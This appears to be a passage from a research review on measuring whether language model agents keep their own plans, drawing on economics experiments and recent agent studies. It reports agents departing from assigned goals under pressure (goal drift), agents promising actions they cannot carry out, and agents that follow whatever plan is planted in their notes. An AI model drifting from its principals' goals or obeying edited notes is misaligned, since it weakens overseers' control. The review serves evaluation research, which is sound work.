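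To correct for this, the study subtracts the logit of the option listed second from that of the option listed first, in each order, then takes half the difference between the two results. This cancels the advantage of being listed first, which is the same in both orders, and leaves the preference, which changes sign. In the example, the result is 2 + 5 = 7 with the safe option first and −2 + 5 = 3 with it second. Half the difference is 2, the model's actual preference. An evaluator who sees only the model's choices can apply the same correction to the log odds of picking the first-listed option in each order, but this takes many runs when the model almost always picks the same position.

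### How many runs a test needs

The number of independent answers needed in each version is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two frequencies. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap that really exists. Near 50%, each term in the brackets is about 0.25. Detecting a gap of 10 points therefore takes about 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.01, or roughly 390 answers per version and 1,950 for all five problems. A gap of 5 points takes four times as many.

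If the evaluator tests each of the four gaps at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm can reach 20%. Testing each at the 1.25% level limits that chance to 5%, but raises the number of answers needed per version to about 560.

If an evaluator runs one prompt 390 times, the result is precise for that prompt but may not hold for another wording. Answers to the same paraphrase form a cluster of similar answers, which carries less information than the same number of independent answers. With *m* answers per paraphrase and a correlation of *ρ* between them, the effective sample size is the total number of answers divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. For the same number of runs, it is therefore better to write more paraphrases than to repeat a few of them many times. If *ρ* is 0.1, 20 paraphrases with 20 runs each are equivalent to only about 138 independent answers, while 100 paraphrases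 with 4 runs each are equivalent to about 308.

The simplest analysis uses each paraphrase in both versions, with both orders of the options, and calculates one gap per paraphrase. Suppose 20 paraphrases have an average gap of 10 points and a standard deviation of 15 (invented numbers). The standard error is 15/√20, or about 3.4 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 17 points. The evaluator should count this as 20 observations, however many times each paraphrase was run.

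Exact repeats are still useful for measuring noise. If the evaluator randomly splits the runs of Problem 2 into two groups, any gap between the groups is due to chance. If the model's choices differ more between paraphrases of Problem 2 than between these groups, wording affects its choices. A gap between Problems 2 and 3 is persuasive evidence of inconsistency only if it is larger than chance and wording would produce.

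### Passing needs a limit on the gap

As with the small groups in the 1998 experiment, failing to find a significant gap does not show that the agent is consistent. If a nonsignificant result counted as a pass, an evaluator could make any agent pass by running it only a few times.

To show consistency, the evaluator must decide in advance on the largest gap that would not matter, say 10 points. The agent passes if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −10 and +10. This equivalence test amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each limit. The table uses invented results near 50% to show how the outcome depends on the gap and the number of runs.

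| Independent runs per version | Observed gap | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 points | −16 to 16 | Undecided |
| 430 | 2 points | −4 to 8 | Passes |
| 430 | 12 points | 6 to 18 | A real gap, and possibly a large one |
| 2,000 | 4 points | 1 to 7 | A real gap, but small enough to pass |

An agent with no gap needs about 430 independent answers per version for an 80% chance of passing with a 10-point limit, and about 1,700 with a 5-point limit. The right limit depends on how the agent will be used. A 5-point gap may be harmless in an agent that sorts records, but costly in one that places thousands of orders a day.

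### Temperature zero and token probabilities

Setting the temperature to 0 seems to avoid these difficulties because it removes the random draw. The noisy agent that took the safe option 88% of the time in one problem and 62% in another now takes it every time in both, so the common ratio effect that the noise had produced disappears. If the model's answer still changes between two versions of a problem, random sampling did not cause the change.

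At temperature 0, a lead of 0.01 logits produces the same answer as a lead of 5. If the options are nearly equal, a different comma could reverse the answer, so a change between one prompt for Problem 2 and one for Problem 3 is weak evidence of inconsistency. The evaluator needs many paraphrases of each problem, with the options in both orders, and can then compare how often the model chooses the gamble in each. Models that run on a company's servers can also give different answers to the same prompt at temperature 0, because small rounding differences depend on which requests the servers process together. Repeating the exact prompt a few times will show whether this happens.

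If the evaluator can read the logits, one pass through the model gives the exact probability of each answer to a given prompt, so repeated runs are unnecessary. The evaluator can also see whether the safe option's advantage has only shrunk, as noise with fixed preferences would predict, or has changed sign. The evaluator still needs to test paraphrases, because the probabilities can vary with the wording.

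Companies often don't reveal the probabilities their models assign to each answer. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* had to estimate them for the OpenAI and Anthropic models by asking each question 20 to 50 times. Even when the probabilities are available, they may not add up to one across the listed answers. Llama 3.1 70B gave about a quarter of the total probability to other tokens, and the evaluator has to decide whether to ignore that share or count it as a refusal to choose.

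When an agent reasons before it acts, the probability of the final letter reveals very little about how random its choice is. The reasoning has usually named an option by then, so the matching letter has a probability close to 1, even if another run would have reached the other option. The randomness is in the reasoning, and the evaluator can measure it only by running the agent from the start many times.

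## Keeping a plan: what counts and how to test it

A test of plan consistency needs a stricter standard than whether the agent did what it said. An agent that announces it will gamble and later gambles may have kept a plan, but it may instead have obeyed an order or copied a line from its own context.

### An exact definition

Let *s* be the option that the agent's plan names for a choice point, and *c* the option it takes there. The agent satisfies plan consistency if *c* = *s* at every choice point it reaches, provided four conditions hold.

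- The agent chose *s* itself, at the start, for that particular choice point.
- On arrival, it knows nothing relevant that the plan did not allow for.
- Both options are still open, on the terms the agent knew when it planned.
- The agent is free to depart from the plan, and nobody penalizes it for doing so.

If the plan was "either will do", choosing either option counts as keeping it. If any of the conditions fails, the run isn't evidence for or against plan consistency, and the evaluator should leave it out.

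A model that reasons in writing may name several options before it settles on one. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tracked which action a model favored as its reasoning went on, and the favorite changed 6.0 times on average before it stopped changing. An evaluator who treated the first option as the plan would mistake ordinary deliberation for a broken plan. The evaluator should instead ask the agent directly for its plan, in a fixed format, and use its final answer.

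### What looks like plan-keeping but isn't

In the records job, for example, once the shared machine has admitted the job, the agent can run method K, which is sure to complete 8 records, or method M, which completes either 14 or none.

**Obeying an instructed plan.** If the user writes "run M if the machine admits you" and the agent runs M, it has followed an instruction. The case is less clear when the agent proposes M and the user replies "fine, go ahead". The agent made the plan, but the user's approval makes it close to an order, so running M no longer shows whether the agent would have kept the plan without that approval. For this reason, nobody should approve the plan during a test.

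**Keeping a goal.** An agent can drop its plan and still pursue the same goal, for example if it planned M but, once admitted, runs K because it is still trying to finish the backlog. But if the plan was only "complete as many records as I can", both methods could fit it, so the agent had no plan for this choice point and the run should not count.

**Repeating an answer under pressure.** Many tests ask a model a question, challenge its answer and see whether it gives in, all at the same point in the decision problem. A test of plan consistency instead moves the agent forward to the decision it planned for and adds no challenge. If the user asks "are you sure about M?" after admission, the test mixes the two. The question contains no facts about M, but the agent may reasonably take it as a hint that the user fears ending up with nothing, which would be a good reason to switch to K. The user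 should therefore stay silent between the plan and the choice.

**Revising a plan after unforeseen news.** News that M now fails half the time would justify a switch, but admission would not, because the plan already allowed for it. An agent that rereads its plan and finds an arithmetic mistake is harder to classify. It had all the facts when it planned, and none have changed, so the definition counts the switch as a violation. But no sensible user would want the agent to stick to the mistake. The evaluator should record such runs separately, as planning errors, and allow the agent as much reasoning before the plan as before the choice.

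**Making a plan that the agent cannot carry out.** *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines promises such as "I'll remind you tomorrow" from agents that cannot restart themselves. An agent might similarly promise to run M when the machine admits the job, although its session will have ended by then. The agent has misjudged what it can do, but it has not abandoned a plan, because it never reaches the choice point. The paper also notes that a promise in an email the agent drafts for its user is not the agent's own commitment. Evaluators who search logs for plans should skip these promises too.

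### A plan is not a commitment

An agent can revise a plan, but not a binding choice. A sophisticated agent plans only what it will do, so it satisfies plan consistency but can violate timing independence. An agent can also satisfy timing independence but violate plan consistency, if it answers carelessly when nothing depends on the answer and carefully when the answer is binding.

To avoid that carelessness, most experimenters replace the revocable plan with an early choice that may determine what subjects are paid. Subjects then answer more seriously, but the experiment becomes closer to a test of timing independence.

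### Bets before and after a signal

Bleichrodt and colleagues had 157 people in Rotterdam bet on the color of a card, with €10 for a correct bet. The first bag held 100 cards, 33 red and 67 blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people dislike betting on unknown odds (economists call this ambiguity aversion), so they bet on red, although blue and yellow each win slightly more often on average (33.5% against 33%).

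The second bag held 200 cards, half with odd numbers and half with even ones. Each half contained 33 red cards, *M* blue ones and 67 − *M* yellow ones, and the subjects did not know *M*. They chose one color to bet on if the card was odd and one if it was even. Betting on blue for odd and yellow for even gave *M* + (67 − *M*) = 67 winning cards out of 200, whatever *M* was. Betting on red for both gave only 66, so it was a dominated choice.

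A randomly chosen participant, who had filled the bag and drawn the card, then announced whether the card was odd or even, and the subjects bet again. If it was odd, a bet on blue now wins on *M* cards out of 100, so the odds are unknown again. An ambiguity-averse subject who switches to red breaks the earlier plan. One who stays with blue keeps the plan but violates separability, because the choice differs from the one made with the first bag, where the problem was the same but had no earlier stage.

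| Subjects | Broke the plan | Violated separability |
|---|---|---|
| All 157 | 34% | 27% |
| The 51 who were ambiguity averse | 47% | 26% |
| The 66 who were neutral about ambiguity | 21% | 21% |

Overall, 66% kept their plan and 73% satisfied separability, but the two percentages come from different scoring rules. Seventeen subjects switched between blue and yellow from one bag to the other, and the researchers counted them as satisfying separability because they may have been indifferent. Without those seventeen, the 73% falls to 62%. The ambiguity-averse row is unaffected because everyone in it had bet on red in the first bag.

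The 66% figure is also on the high side because it includes 43 people who chose the dominated bet, red for both, and then bet on red again. Bleichrodt and colleagues think these people were taking a mental shortcut to known odds, not sticking to a plan. When the researchers stop counting them as plan-keepers, the share falls to 39% (61 of 157). Excluding them from the sample altogether would give 54% (61 of 114).

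The 43 kept their plan by the definition, but they had no reason to break it, because red offered known odds both before and after the announcement. Of the 22 ambiguity-averse subjects who started with the blue and yellow combination, 17 switched to red and only 4 kept their plan. These subjects' plans conflicted with what they wanted later, and a test of an agent should likewise look for choices that create such a conflict.

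The "plan" here was a real bet with a 1 in 4 chance of determining the subject's pay, and the subjects did not know they would bet again. The study therefore compares an early choice that seemed final with a later choice by the same person, which is closer to a test of timing independence than of plan consistency. Subjects could not plan around a second bet they did not expect, so the experiment can't separate naive, resolute and sophisticated subjects.

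### Planning to stop after losses

Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2023) studied revocable plans in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, using the records of 187,521 customers of an online brokerage, most of whom traded currencies. The brokerage required a trader who opened a position to set two limits, a loss and a gain at which it would close the position automatically. Traders could move the limits later or close the position by hand.

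Of the traders, 46% usually planned to get out after a smaller loss than gain, and 32% usually planned the reverse. They then deviated from their plans. The most common response to a loss was to move the loss limit further away, while the most common response to a gain was to sell before reaching the gain limit. With borrowed money included, the median position opened with a gain limit 3.9 percentage points wider than its loss limit, and closed with a loss limit 5.5 points wider than its gain limit.

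Loss limits are meant for falling prices, so these look like broken plans. But a trader can also learn something from a falling price, or from whatever caused it, that may justify the revision. Heimer and colleagues ruled this out in an experiment with 295 people recruited online. In each round, participants could stake 50 cents on a fair coin toss. One group of 99 could play up to 26 rounds and stop whenever they liked. Another 99 had the same 26 rounds but first set loss and gain limits that they could not change. The remaining 97 could play only one round.

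Among those who set limits and played, 84% planned to stop sooner after losses than after gains. Their average limits were a loss of $4.20 and a gain of $7.99. People in the group without limits were over 20 percentage points more likely to continue after losing the first round than after winning it. Everyone knew the coin was fair, so they had no reason to think a loss changed the odds of the next toss.

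Heimer and colleagues favor an explanation that resembles one for the common ratio effect. Over two rounds, for example, a plan to stop after a loss gives a 1 in 4 chance of winning $1, a 1 in 4 chance of breaking even and a 1 in 2 chance of losing 50 cents. People who give small probabilities too much weight find the chance of $1 attractive. After a win, that chance rises to 1 in 2 and they no longer give it extra weight, while after a loss, people tend to take risks to get back to zero. The plan seems to have reflected a real preference. When the researchers offered 148 other people plain lotteries with the two patterns of results, 77% of those who took a risk chose the pattern that the plans would have produced.

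Some people apparently foresee the change. With binding limits, 94 of the 99 people started playing, a share 13 percentage points higher than in the group without binding limits. Naive people would see no benefit in such limits, because they already expect to follow their plan.

The main experiment compares a binding plan in one group with free choices in another, so it tests timing independence. A smaller experiment with 149 people comes much closer to testing plan consistency. Everyone set limits before learning whether they would be binding, which gave them a reason to answer seriously. Some then learned that they could override their limits. Of those who reached a limit, 80.7% kept playing.

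Even this is not a plan in the strict sense. Someone whose limits may bind has reason to state the limits she wants to be held to, even if she expects to break them when they don't bind. A sophisticated person who did this would wrongly count as a plan-breaker. But people were as willing to start playing with revocable limits as with binding ones, which suggests that most of them expected to keep to their limits. Heimer and colleagues call this an "illusion of commitment".

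### What a discounting questionnaire measures

Researchers also often study inconsistency through time preferences. Someone may prefer $100 today to $105 next week, yet prefer $105 in five weeks to $100 in four. Halevy (2015) showed in *Time Consistency* that these preferences do not imply that the person will change her mind in four weeks and take the $100. He asked students in Vancouver two questions, then a third four weeks later.

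| When he asked | Options | Smallest later sum the student accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Week 0 | $100 now, or a later sum in one week | *x*₁ |
| Week 0 | $100 in week 4, or a later sum in week 5 | *x*₂ |
| Week 4 | $100 now, or a later sum in one week | *x*₃ |

Each pair of answers tests a different property.

- Stationarity means that, judged from one date, adding the same delay to both payments doesn't change the choice, so *x*₁ = *x*₂.
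- Time invariance means that the same question gets the same answer at a later date, so *x*₁ = *x*₃.
- Time consistency means that the student ranks the same two dated payments alike at both times, so *x*₂ = *x*₃.

Any two of these equations imply the third, but one alone implies neither of the others. Suppose a student does not yet trust the experimenter to pay. She might want $105 to wait a week now, but only $102 to wait from week 4 to week 5, because by then she will know that he pays. If she still accepts $102 when week 4 arrives, she is time consistent but violates stationarity. Another student initially asks for $102 for both waits, then runs out of cash and wants $106 in week 4. He satisfies stationarity but is time inconsistent. *Time consistency and stationarity* argues that stationarity has no intuitive appeal. In its example, a person's preferences about wine violate stationarity,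 but she never disagrees with her future self about whether to have wine on day 10.

Both kinds of student turned up often. The table shows the 117 students in Halevy's main experiment.

| | Time consistent | Not time consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 41 | 25 |
| Not stationary | 15 | 36 |

Someone who had asked only the two questions in week 0 would have misjudged 40 of the 117 students (34%), and 15 of the 59 (25%) in a second experiment. Some of these mismatches may be small differences between answers, since even a $1 difference counts as a change of mind in the table. If a $1 difference is allowed, the share of time-consistent students in the main experiment rises from 48% to 60%.

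Halevy hid the early answers in week 4 so that students could not copy them. His main experiment also gave the early and late choices equal chances of counting, which may hide some inconsistency. In *Temptation*, Reddinger (2024) asked workers on a Monday to split a load of counting tasks between that Wednesday and the next, then asked them again on the first Wednesday. When they knew that the second choice would count, they gave future effort only 0.581 times the weight of effort on the same day, so they put off work they had planned. When each choice had a 10% chance of counting, the figure was 1.009, which means no bias toward the present. If the same holds for bets and money, experiments that pay for one randomly drawn choice understate how often people break their plans.

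Studies of language models have so far mostly asked the questions from week 0. Fish and colleagues had 16 models choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and a larger sum after a delay of one month to five years. The answers implied annual interest rates from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The study fairly describes these rates as a measure of patience. Its reliability score measures how well a single interest rate fits a model's answers. A high score therefore means that the answers agree with each other, but it doesn't show whether the model would carry out a plan.

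Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues come closer in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024). In one call, they offered each of 20 models a smaller reward now or a larger one later. In a separate call, they offered the same pair with both dates far in the future. They counted a switch from the smaller reward to the larger as hyperbolic discounting. In Halevy's terms, they compared *x*₁ with *x*₂, which tests stationarity.

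One can reasonably defend using such a questionnaire on a model. If the prompt gives no date and the model has no memory, the question in week 4 is word for word the first question from week 0. Time invariance then holds automatically, apart from sampling noise, so by Halevy's result a model that violates stationarity must also violate time consistency.

But the questionnaire only covers separate calls in which the model never made a plan. An agent at work can usually read its plan when the time comes to act. A resolute agent might therefore violate stationarity in every questionnaire and still do what it planned. Stationary answers don't guarantee plan-keeping either, since an agent that gives them might still drop a plan because the plan is missing from its memory. The questionnaire is still useful for finding choices on which the agent's preference is likely to change, and a test of plan-keeping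 should begin with those choices.

### A test with four arms

The test needs a choice where the agent tends to plan one option but later prefer another. In the Nottingham tree, the evaluator can vary the sure amount until the agent usually commits to the gamble in Problem 3 but usually takes the sure amount in Problem 1. If no amount produces this pattern, the agent has no change of preference to resist, and even a perfect record of keeping plans would be as uninformative as that of the 43 people who bet on red twice. If £8 works, for example, the evaluator then runs the tree with that amount in four ways.

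1. **Visible plan.** The agent reads the description of the tree and answers the question "If you get a green square, what will you do?" It picks a square, gets a green one and chooses freely, with its plan still in the context.
2. **Removed plan.** The agent answers the same question, but before the choice the evaluator replaces the answer, and any reasoning about it, with a line stating that the agent has answered.
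3. **No plan.** Nobody asks for a plan. This is Problem 2.
4. **Priced commitment.** Nobody asks for a plan, but before picking a square the agent may fix its choice in advance, at a cost of 50p from any prize it wins. If it declines, it chooses freely after the green square.

The first two prompts should state that the agent may change its mind. The question should be worded "what will you do", because "what would be best" is a request for advice and "what do you want to be held to" is a request for a commitment.

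The evaluator can create the first two arms by forking the same run just after the agent makes its plan. Each pair of copies then shares one plan and differs only in whether the agent can still read it. If the agent has files or a separate memory, the evaluator must also remove the plan from those in the copy that shouldn't have access to it.

A bare model's plan can affect its later choice only through text. If that text is removed, the two can agree only because the model tends to give similar answers at both points. Suppose a model plans to gamble in 70% of runs and, with the plan removed, gambles in 40% (invented numbers). Plan and choice then agree by chance in 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 46% of runs. If they agree in 90% of runs when the plan is visible, the evaluator should compare that rate with 46%. The evaluator should also report the rate separately for runs with a plan to gamble,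 because in those runs the plan conflicts with the choice the model usually makes without it.

The third arm shows whether asking for a plan is enough to change the choice. If the agent gambles more often when its plan has been removed than when it was never asked for one, either the request changed its reasoning or the evaluator failed to remove every trace of the plan.

A high rate of plan-following in the first arm could come from copying. To check this, the evaluator can swap in the opposite plan from another run of the same model. If the agent follows the swapped plan just as often, it treats whatever plan it finds as an instruction. That may be good enough for a developer who wants plans carried out, but anyone who can edit the agent's notes could steer it.

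The fourth arm tests whether the agent foresees its own change of mind. An agent that expects to follow its plan has no reason to pay, whether that expectation is right (a resolute agent) or wrong (a naive one). An agent whose preferences follow expected utility has no reason to pay either, because the commitment only gives it what it would choose anyway, minus 50p. A sophisticated agent expects to end up with a 0.25 chance of £8 if it doesn't pay, so it pays if it prefers the 0.2 chance of £13.50 it would get by paying.

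Refusing to pay is harder to interpret. The price may be too high, or the agent may dislike deciding early, as the students who bid for decision trees in Hey and Paradiso's experiment apparently did. The evaluator should therefore try several prices, including zero and a small bonus for committing. An agent that refuses even the bonus probably objects to commitment itself. Accepting at a price of zero proves little, since an agent that expects to gamble anyway loses nothing by committing.

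The table shows what the main patterns would mean for an agent that takes the £8 in Problem 1 and commits to the gamble in Problem 3. The second, third and fourth columns give its choice after the green square. In real data the patterns will be tendencies, so the evaluator should report the share of runs that fit each one.

| Stated plan | Plan visible | Plan removed | No plan | Priced commitment | Meaning |
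|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | Gamble | £8 | £8 | Declines | The agent keeps its plan only while it can read it |
| Gamble | £8 | £8 | £8 | Declines | Naive: it breaks its plan and does not see this coming |
| £8 | £8 | £8 | £8 | Pays to fix the gamble | Sophisticated: it keeps its plan but would rather have been bound |
| Gamble | £8 | £8 | £8 | Pays to fix the gamble | It foresees the change, so the stated plan was a wish |
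| Gamble | Gamble | Gamble | £8 | Declines | Being asked for a plan changes the choice, or a trace of the plan remains |
| Gamble | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble | Declines | It lets the past risk count, as Machina recommends, and needs no written plan |

The first two patterns need different fixes. An agent with the first pattern needs a memory that reliably preserves its plan. An agent with the second breaks its plan even when it can see the plan, so better memory would not help. Its developer could instead have the software carry out the planned choice automatically, unless unforeseen news arrives.

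## How far language model agents carry out their plans

Researchers have mostly studied whether agents follow their plans in long jobs, such as fixing software, rather than in choices between a sure thing and a gamble. In a long job, an agent may leave out a planned step because it has lost track of the plan, can't do the step, or has learned that the step is pointless. Only some of these omissions involve any inconsistency, but a count of missed steps doesn't distinguish between them.

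### Plans that a developer wrote

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied SWE-agent, a coding agent whose standard instructions contain a four-phase plan for fixing a reported bug: find the relevant code (navigation), write a test that makes the bug appear (reproduction), change the code (patch) and test the change (validation). The researchers ran it with GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small on 497 real bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified and 31 from the harder SWE-bench Pro. They used eight versions of the instructions: the standard plan, no plan, the standard plan repeated every five steps, and five altered plans. Including repeats, they did 21,120 runs.

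Software labelled each action with its phase, and two people who labelled 320 of the actions by hand agreed with it almost perfectly. The compliance score then combines three fractions.

- Coverage is the share of the planned phases that appear at least once.
- Order is the largest share of the planned phases whose first appearances follow the planned order.
- Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by that number plus any other kinds of phase in the run.

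The score is the cube root of the product of coverage, order and fidelity. An agent that finds the code, patches it and submits the result has skipped half the plan. Its coverage and order are both 0.5 and its fidelity is 1, so it scores (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.63. An agent can lose points for being thorough. If it completes all four phases and also runs the project's existing tests, its fidelity falls to 4/5 and it scores 0.93.

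An agent can get a high score without following the plan. Devstral-small mostly went through the four phases in order even when it had no plan, presumably because of its training. The altered plan that moved patching ahead of reproduction is more informative because its order differs from the agent's usual one. Devstral-small still tended to reproduce the bug first, and its order score was 0.71–0.75, compared with 0.97–0.99 when it received the standard plan every five steps.

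Those reminders raised compliance for DeepSeek-V3 and left it about the same for the other three models, and all four fixed more bugs. The DeepSeek-V3 result fits Liu and colleagues' suspicion that the plan loses influence as error messages and file contents fill the context. But GPT-5 mini still covered only 71–75% of the phases when reminded of the plan every five steps, which does not fit that explanation. It often skipped reproducing easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones, so it seems more likely to have judged some phases unnecessary than to have forgotten them.

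Every model fixed fewer bugs without a plan, but an incomplete plan did more harm than no plan. Without a plan, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small sometimes reproduced the bug anyway. When the plan listed every phase except reproduction, they did so less often and fixed fewer bugs. GPT-5 mini also did much worse when the plan left out validation, because it submitted faulty patches that it would otherwise have corrected. The models apparently treated a missing phase as something they should not do. DeepSeek-R1 also did badly, partly because it wrote its tool commands in the wrong format in 349 runs without the reproduction phase, and many of these runs ended early.

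With the standard plan, each model also consistently failed to fix between 4 and 16 bugs that it consistently fixed without a plan. In these cases, the plan had led the agent to write a faulty reproduction test, and the agent then kept changing its patch to pass that test.

These results only show how well the agent follows a plan it was given, since it never chose the four phases. Other studies would still benefit from including no-plan runs, because they show how much of the apparent plan-keeping would have happened without the plan.

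### Plans that the agents wrote themselves

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing plan consistency, because its agents wrote their own plans. The researchers tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B on four benchmarks: household chores in a simulated home (ALFWorld), website tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena), and SWE-bench Verified. The model first chose whether to write a fixed list, a list to revise after each step, a list divided into subgoals, or several alternative plans. The software then passed the plan to an ordinary agent loop, in which the model picks one action at a time and can ignore the plan.

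A rule-based program compared the plan with the actions. It removed steps that named no action, then checked whether the remaining steps all appeared in the planned order. Extra actions between steps were allowed, but a run failed if any step was missing. The table gives the share of runs that passed, as a range across the three models.

| Benchmark | All plans | Plans of 4–5 steps | Plans of 6–7 steps |
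|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 37–50% | 5–21% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 25–39% | 13–31% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% | 13–26% | 4–16% |
| WebArena | 42–68% | 59–69% | 40–64% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22–45% for the first three benchmarks, which leaves out Gemma-4-26B's 12% on SWE-bench Verified.

When a plan counts as completed only if the agent carries out every step, completion rates fall with plan length even if the agent is equally reliable at every step. A decline alone therefore doesn't establish Oota and colleagues' conclusion that agents deviate more from longer plans. A model that carries out each step with probability 0.81 completes 43% of four-step plans (0.81⁴) and 23% of seven-step plans (0.81⁷). DeepSeek-V4's drop on Mind2Web, from 39% to 31%, is no steeper than that. Gemma-4-26B's drop on ALFWorld, from 50% to 5%, is far steeper and needs another explanation.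 The limit of 24 actions per run may be the cause, since an agent that spends many of them looking for an object may run out before its last step.

The rule also has no exception for good reasons to change the plan. One of the plans in the paper is to go to the countertop, take a mug from it, clean the mug and put it in the coffee machine. If the mug turned out to be on a table, the agent would have to drop the second step, and the program could not take the reason into account. The problem is worst for plans that the agent is supposed to revise after each step. An agent that declares such a plan and then revises it can fail the check even though it has done what it said.

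People also found these runs hard to judge. Two annotators read 100 ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.35 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). The program's kappa was 0.31 with one annotator and 0.34 with the other, so it is about as reliable as a second person. But the low agreement also means that "kept the plan" has no settled meaning on tasks like these, so the pass rates are rough.

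In a further condition, the researchers built software to control the order of the steps. It had the model try about three alternative plans, each from a fresh start, and kept the most promising attempt. The headline result was a rise in DeepSeek-V4's success rate on ALFWorld from 48% to 92%. The software beat three ordinary runs judged in the same way, so extra attempts do not explain the whole gain, but the comparison provides little evidence about keeping to one plan.

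The software for fixed lists allows no replanning, so it gives a better idea of what strict plan-keeping is worth.

| Model and benchmark | Success with the plan only as text | Success when software enforces a fixed list |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4, ALFWorld | 48% | 56% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, ALFWorld | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma-4-26B, ALFWorld | 15% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V4, SWE-bench Verified | 36% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V4, WebArena | 47% | 37% |

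Gemma-4-26B gained a great deal from enforcement. The other two models gained little, and DeepSeek-V4 did worse with enforcement on WebArena, so many of these two models' departures from the plan must have been harmless or sensible. The comparison isn't exact, because the model could pick any of the four kinds of plan in the text condition, but it suggests that a failed check is not always a fault.

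In these experiments, the agent makes the plan and is free to depart from it, as a test of plan consistency requires. They fail the condition that nothing unforeseen happens, because an agent in an unfamiliar house learns something at almost every step. They also lack a baseline, which could come from checking the actions of agents that did the same tasks without a written plan against plans from other runs. If, say, 20% of those runs matched a plan the agent had never seen, a pass rate of 25% would be weak evidence that having the plan made any difference.

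### Staying with an earlier decision

Lee and Park (2026), in *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, replaced the long job with eight dilemmas they wrote in Korean about student life, none of which had a correct answer. A model sorted the information into facts, assumptions and emotions, chose an action and gave a reason. The researchers then put this output back into the context and had the model choose again. Their flip rate is the share of matched answers in which the action changed.

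Across 19 older models, the flip rate ranged from 0.01 to 0.85. The 12 newer models averaged 0.069, and six of them never changed their action. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 0.644 accounts for most of that average, and the other eleven averaged less than 0.02. We therefore can't infer anything about current models from the flip rates above 0.8 in some older ones.

In the newer models, the flip rate was 0.385 when models answered in a structured format without seeing their earlier answer, and 0.069 when they used the same format and saw it. Lee and Park credit this 82% reduction to seeing the earlier answer. But the rate was 0.080 in a control condition with ordinary free-form answers, so the structured format may have caused most of the instability that seeing the earlier answer removed. One of the two researchers has applied for patents on the method.

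The model answers the same question twice at the same point, so the flip rate measures whether it repeats an answer, not whether it keeps a plan. When the researchers repeated the second turn with the same first answer fed back, models nearly always chose the same action, so the flips were not random. Some older models responded to seeing their earlier answer by choosing something else, perhaps because training had rewarded them for improving on a draft. Tests that leave the plan in view could therefore make such a model less likely to carry it out.

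*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapts the Stanford marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and receive two. Each run took place over time, in up to 20 steps. At each step, the agent either waited or took its single marshmallow, which ended the run. Eight models, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, DeepSeek-3.1 and Llama 3.1 8B, completed 84,540 runs. The researchers varied whether agents could see what others did, whether they had to question themselves before acting, and what character they played.

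The analysis uses survival methods, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live after treatment. Its main measure is the hazard, the chance that an agent claims its marshmallow at a given step if it has waited until then. Unlike a final success rate, the hazard shows when agents give up.

Of all agents, 17.6% claimed early, including 6.2% that claimed at the first opportunity. The agents that claimed at the first opportunity never started waiting, so they can hardly have abandoned a plan to wait. For the rest, a constant chance of a random slip of about 0.7% per step would produce the observed total over 20 steps, even if the agents' preferences never changed.

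Playing a child multiplied an agent's odds of claiming at each step by 8.65 compared with playing an adult, and playing an old person multiplied them by 5.60. When the researchers removed the characters, nearly every agent waited to the end. Many agents therefore claimed early because their character gave them a reason to, as when an agent was told that it was a child who craves marshmallows.

An agent at step 15 has only a few steps left to wait for the same prize, so if the prize was worth a 20-step wait, it should be worth the remaining steps too. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral-Small nevertheless had a second rise in the hazard of claiming over roughly the last six steps. Across all the models, 19.7% of the stated reasons for late claims mentioned fatigue or boredom. Bogdanov and colleagues think the models have learned how people talk about waiting, and do not take these reasons literally.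 They leave open how much the task itself encourages such explanations.

Nobody asked the agents at the start how long they meant to wait, so an agent that claims at step 15 may have broken a plan, carried one out or never had one. Asking them before the first step, then asking again with the first answer removed from the context, would make the experiment much closer to a test of plan consistency.

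### Goals that slip

An older line of research measures whether an agent keeps pursuing its assigned goal. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models manage a simulated stock portfolio. The assigned goal was either to maximize profits or to minimize carbon emissions, which required different stocks. News stories and emails then pressured the agent toward the other goal without ordering it to switch. The drift score measures how much smaller a share of its budget the agent invests in line with its assigned goal than in a run without that pressure.

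When the instructions stated the profit goal only once, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Telling the agent that profit was its only goal and that it should ignore emissions reduced drift significantly. In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profits until the fund reached a certain size and then switch to low emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, but in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell all the wrong stocks it already held.

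Most of these results no longer describe current models. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 2025 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. All of them held the profit goal for 30 steps under the original pressure, with only minor fluctuations, while GPT-4o mini still drifted.

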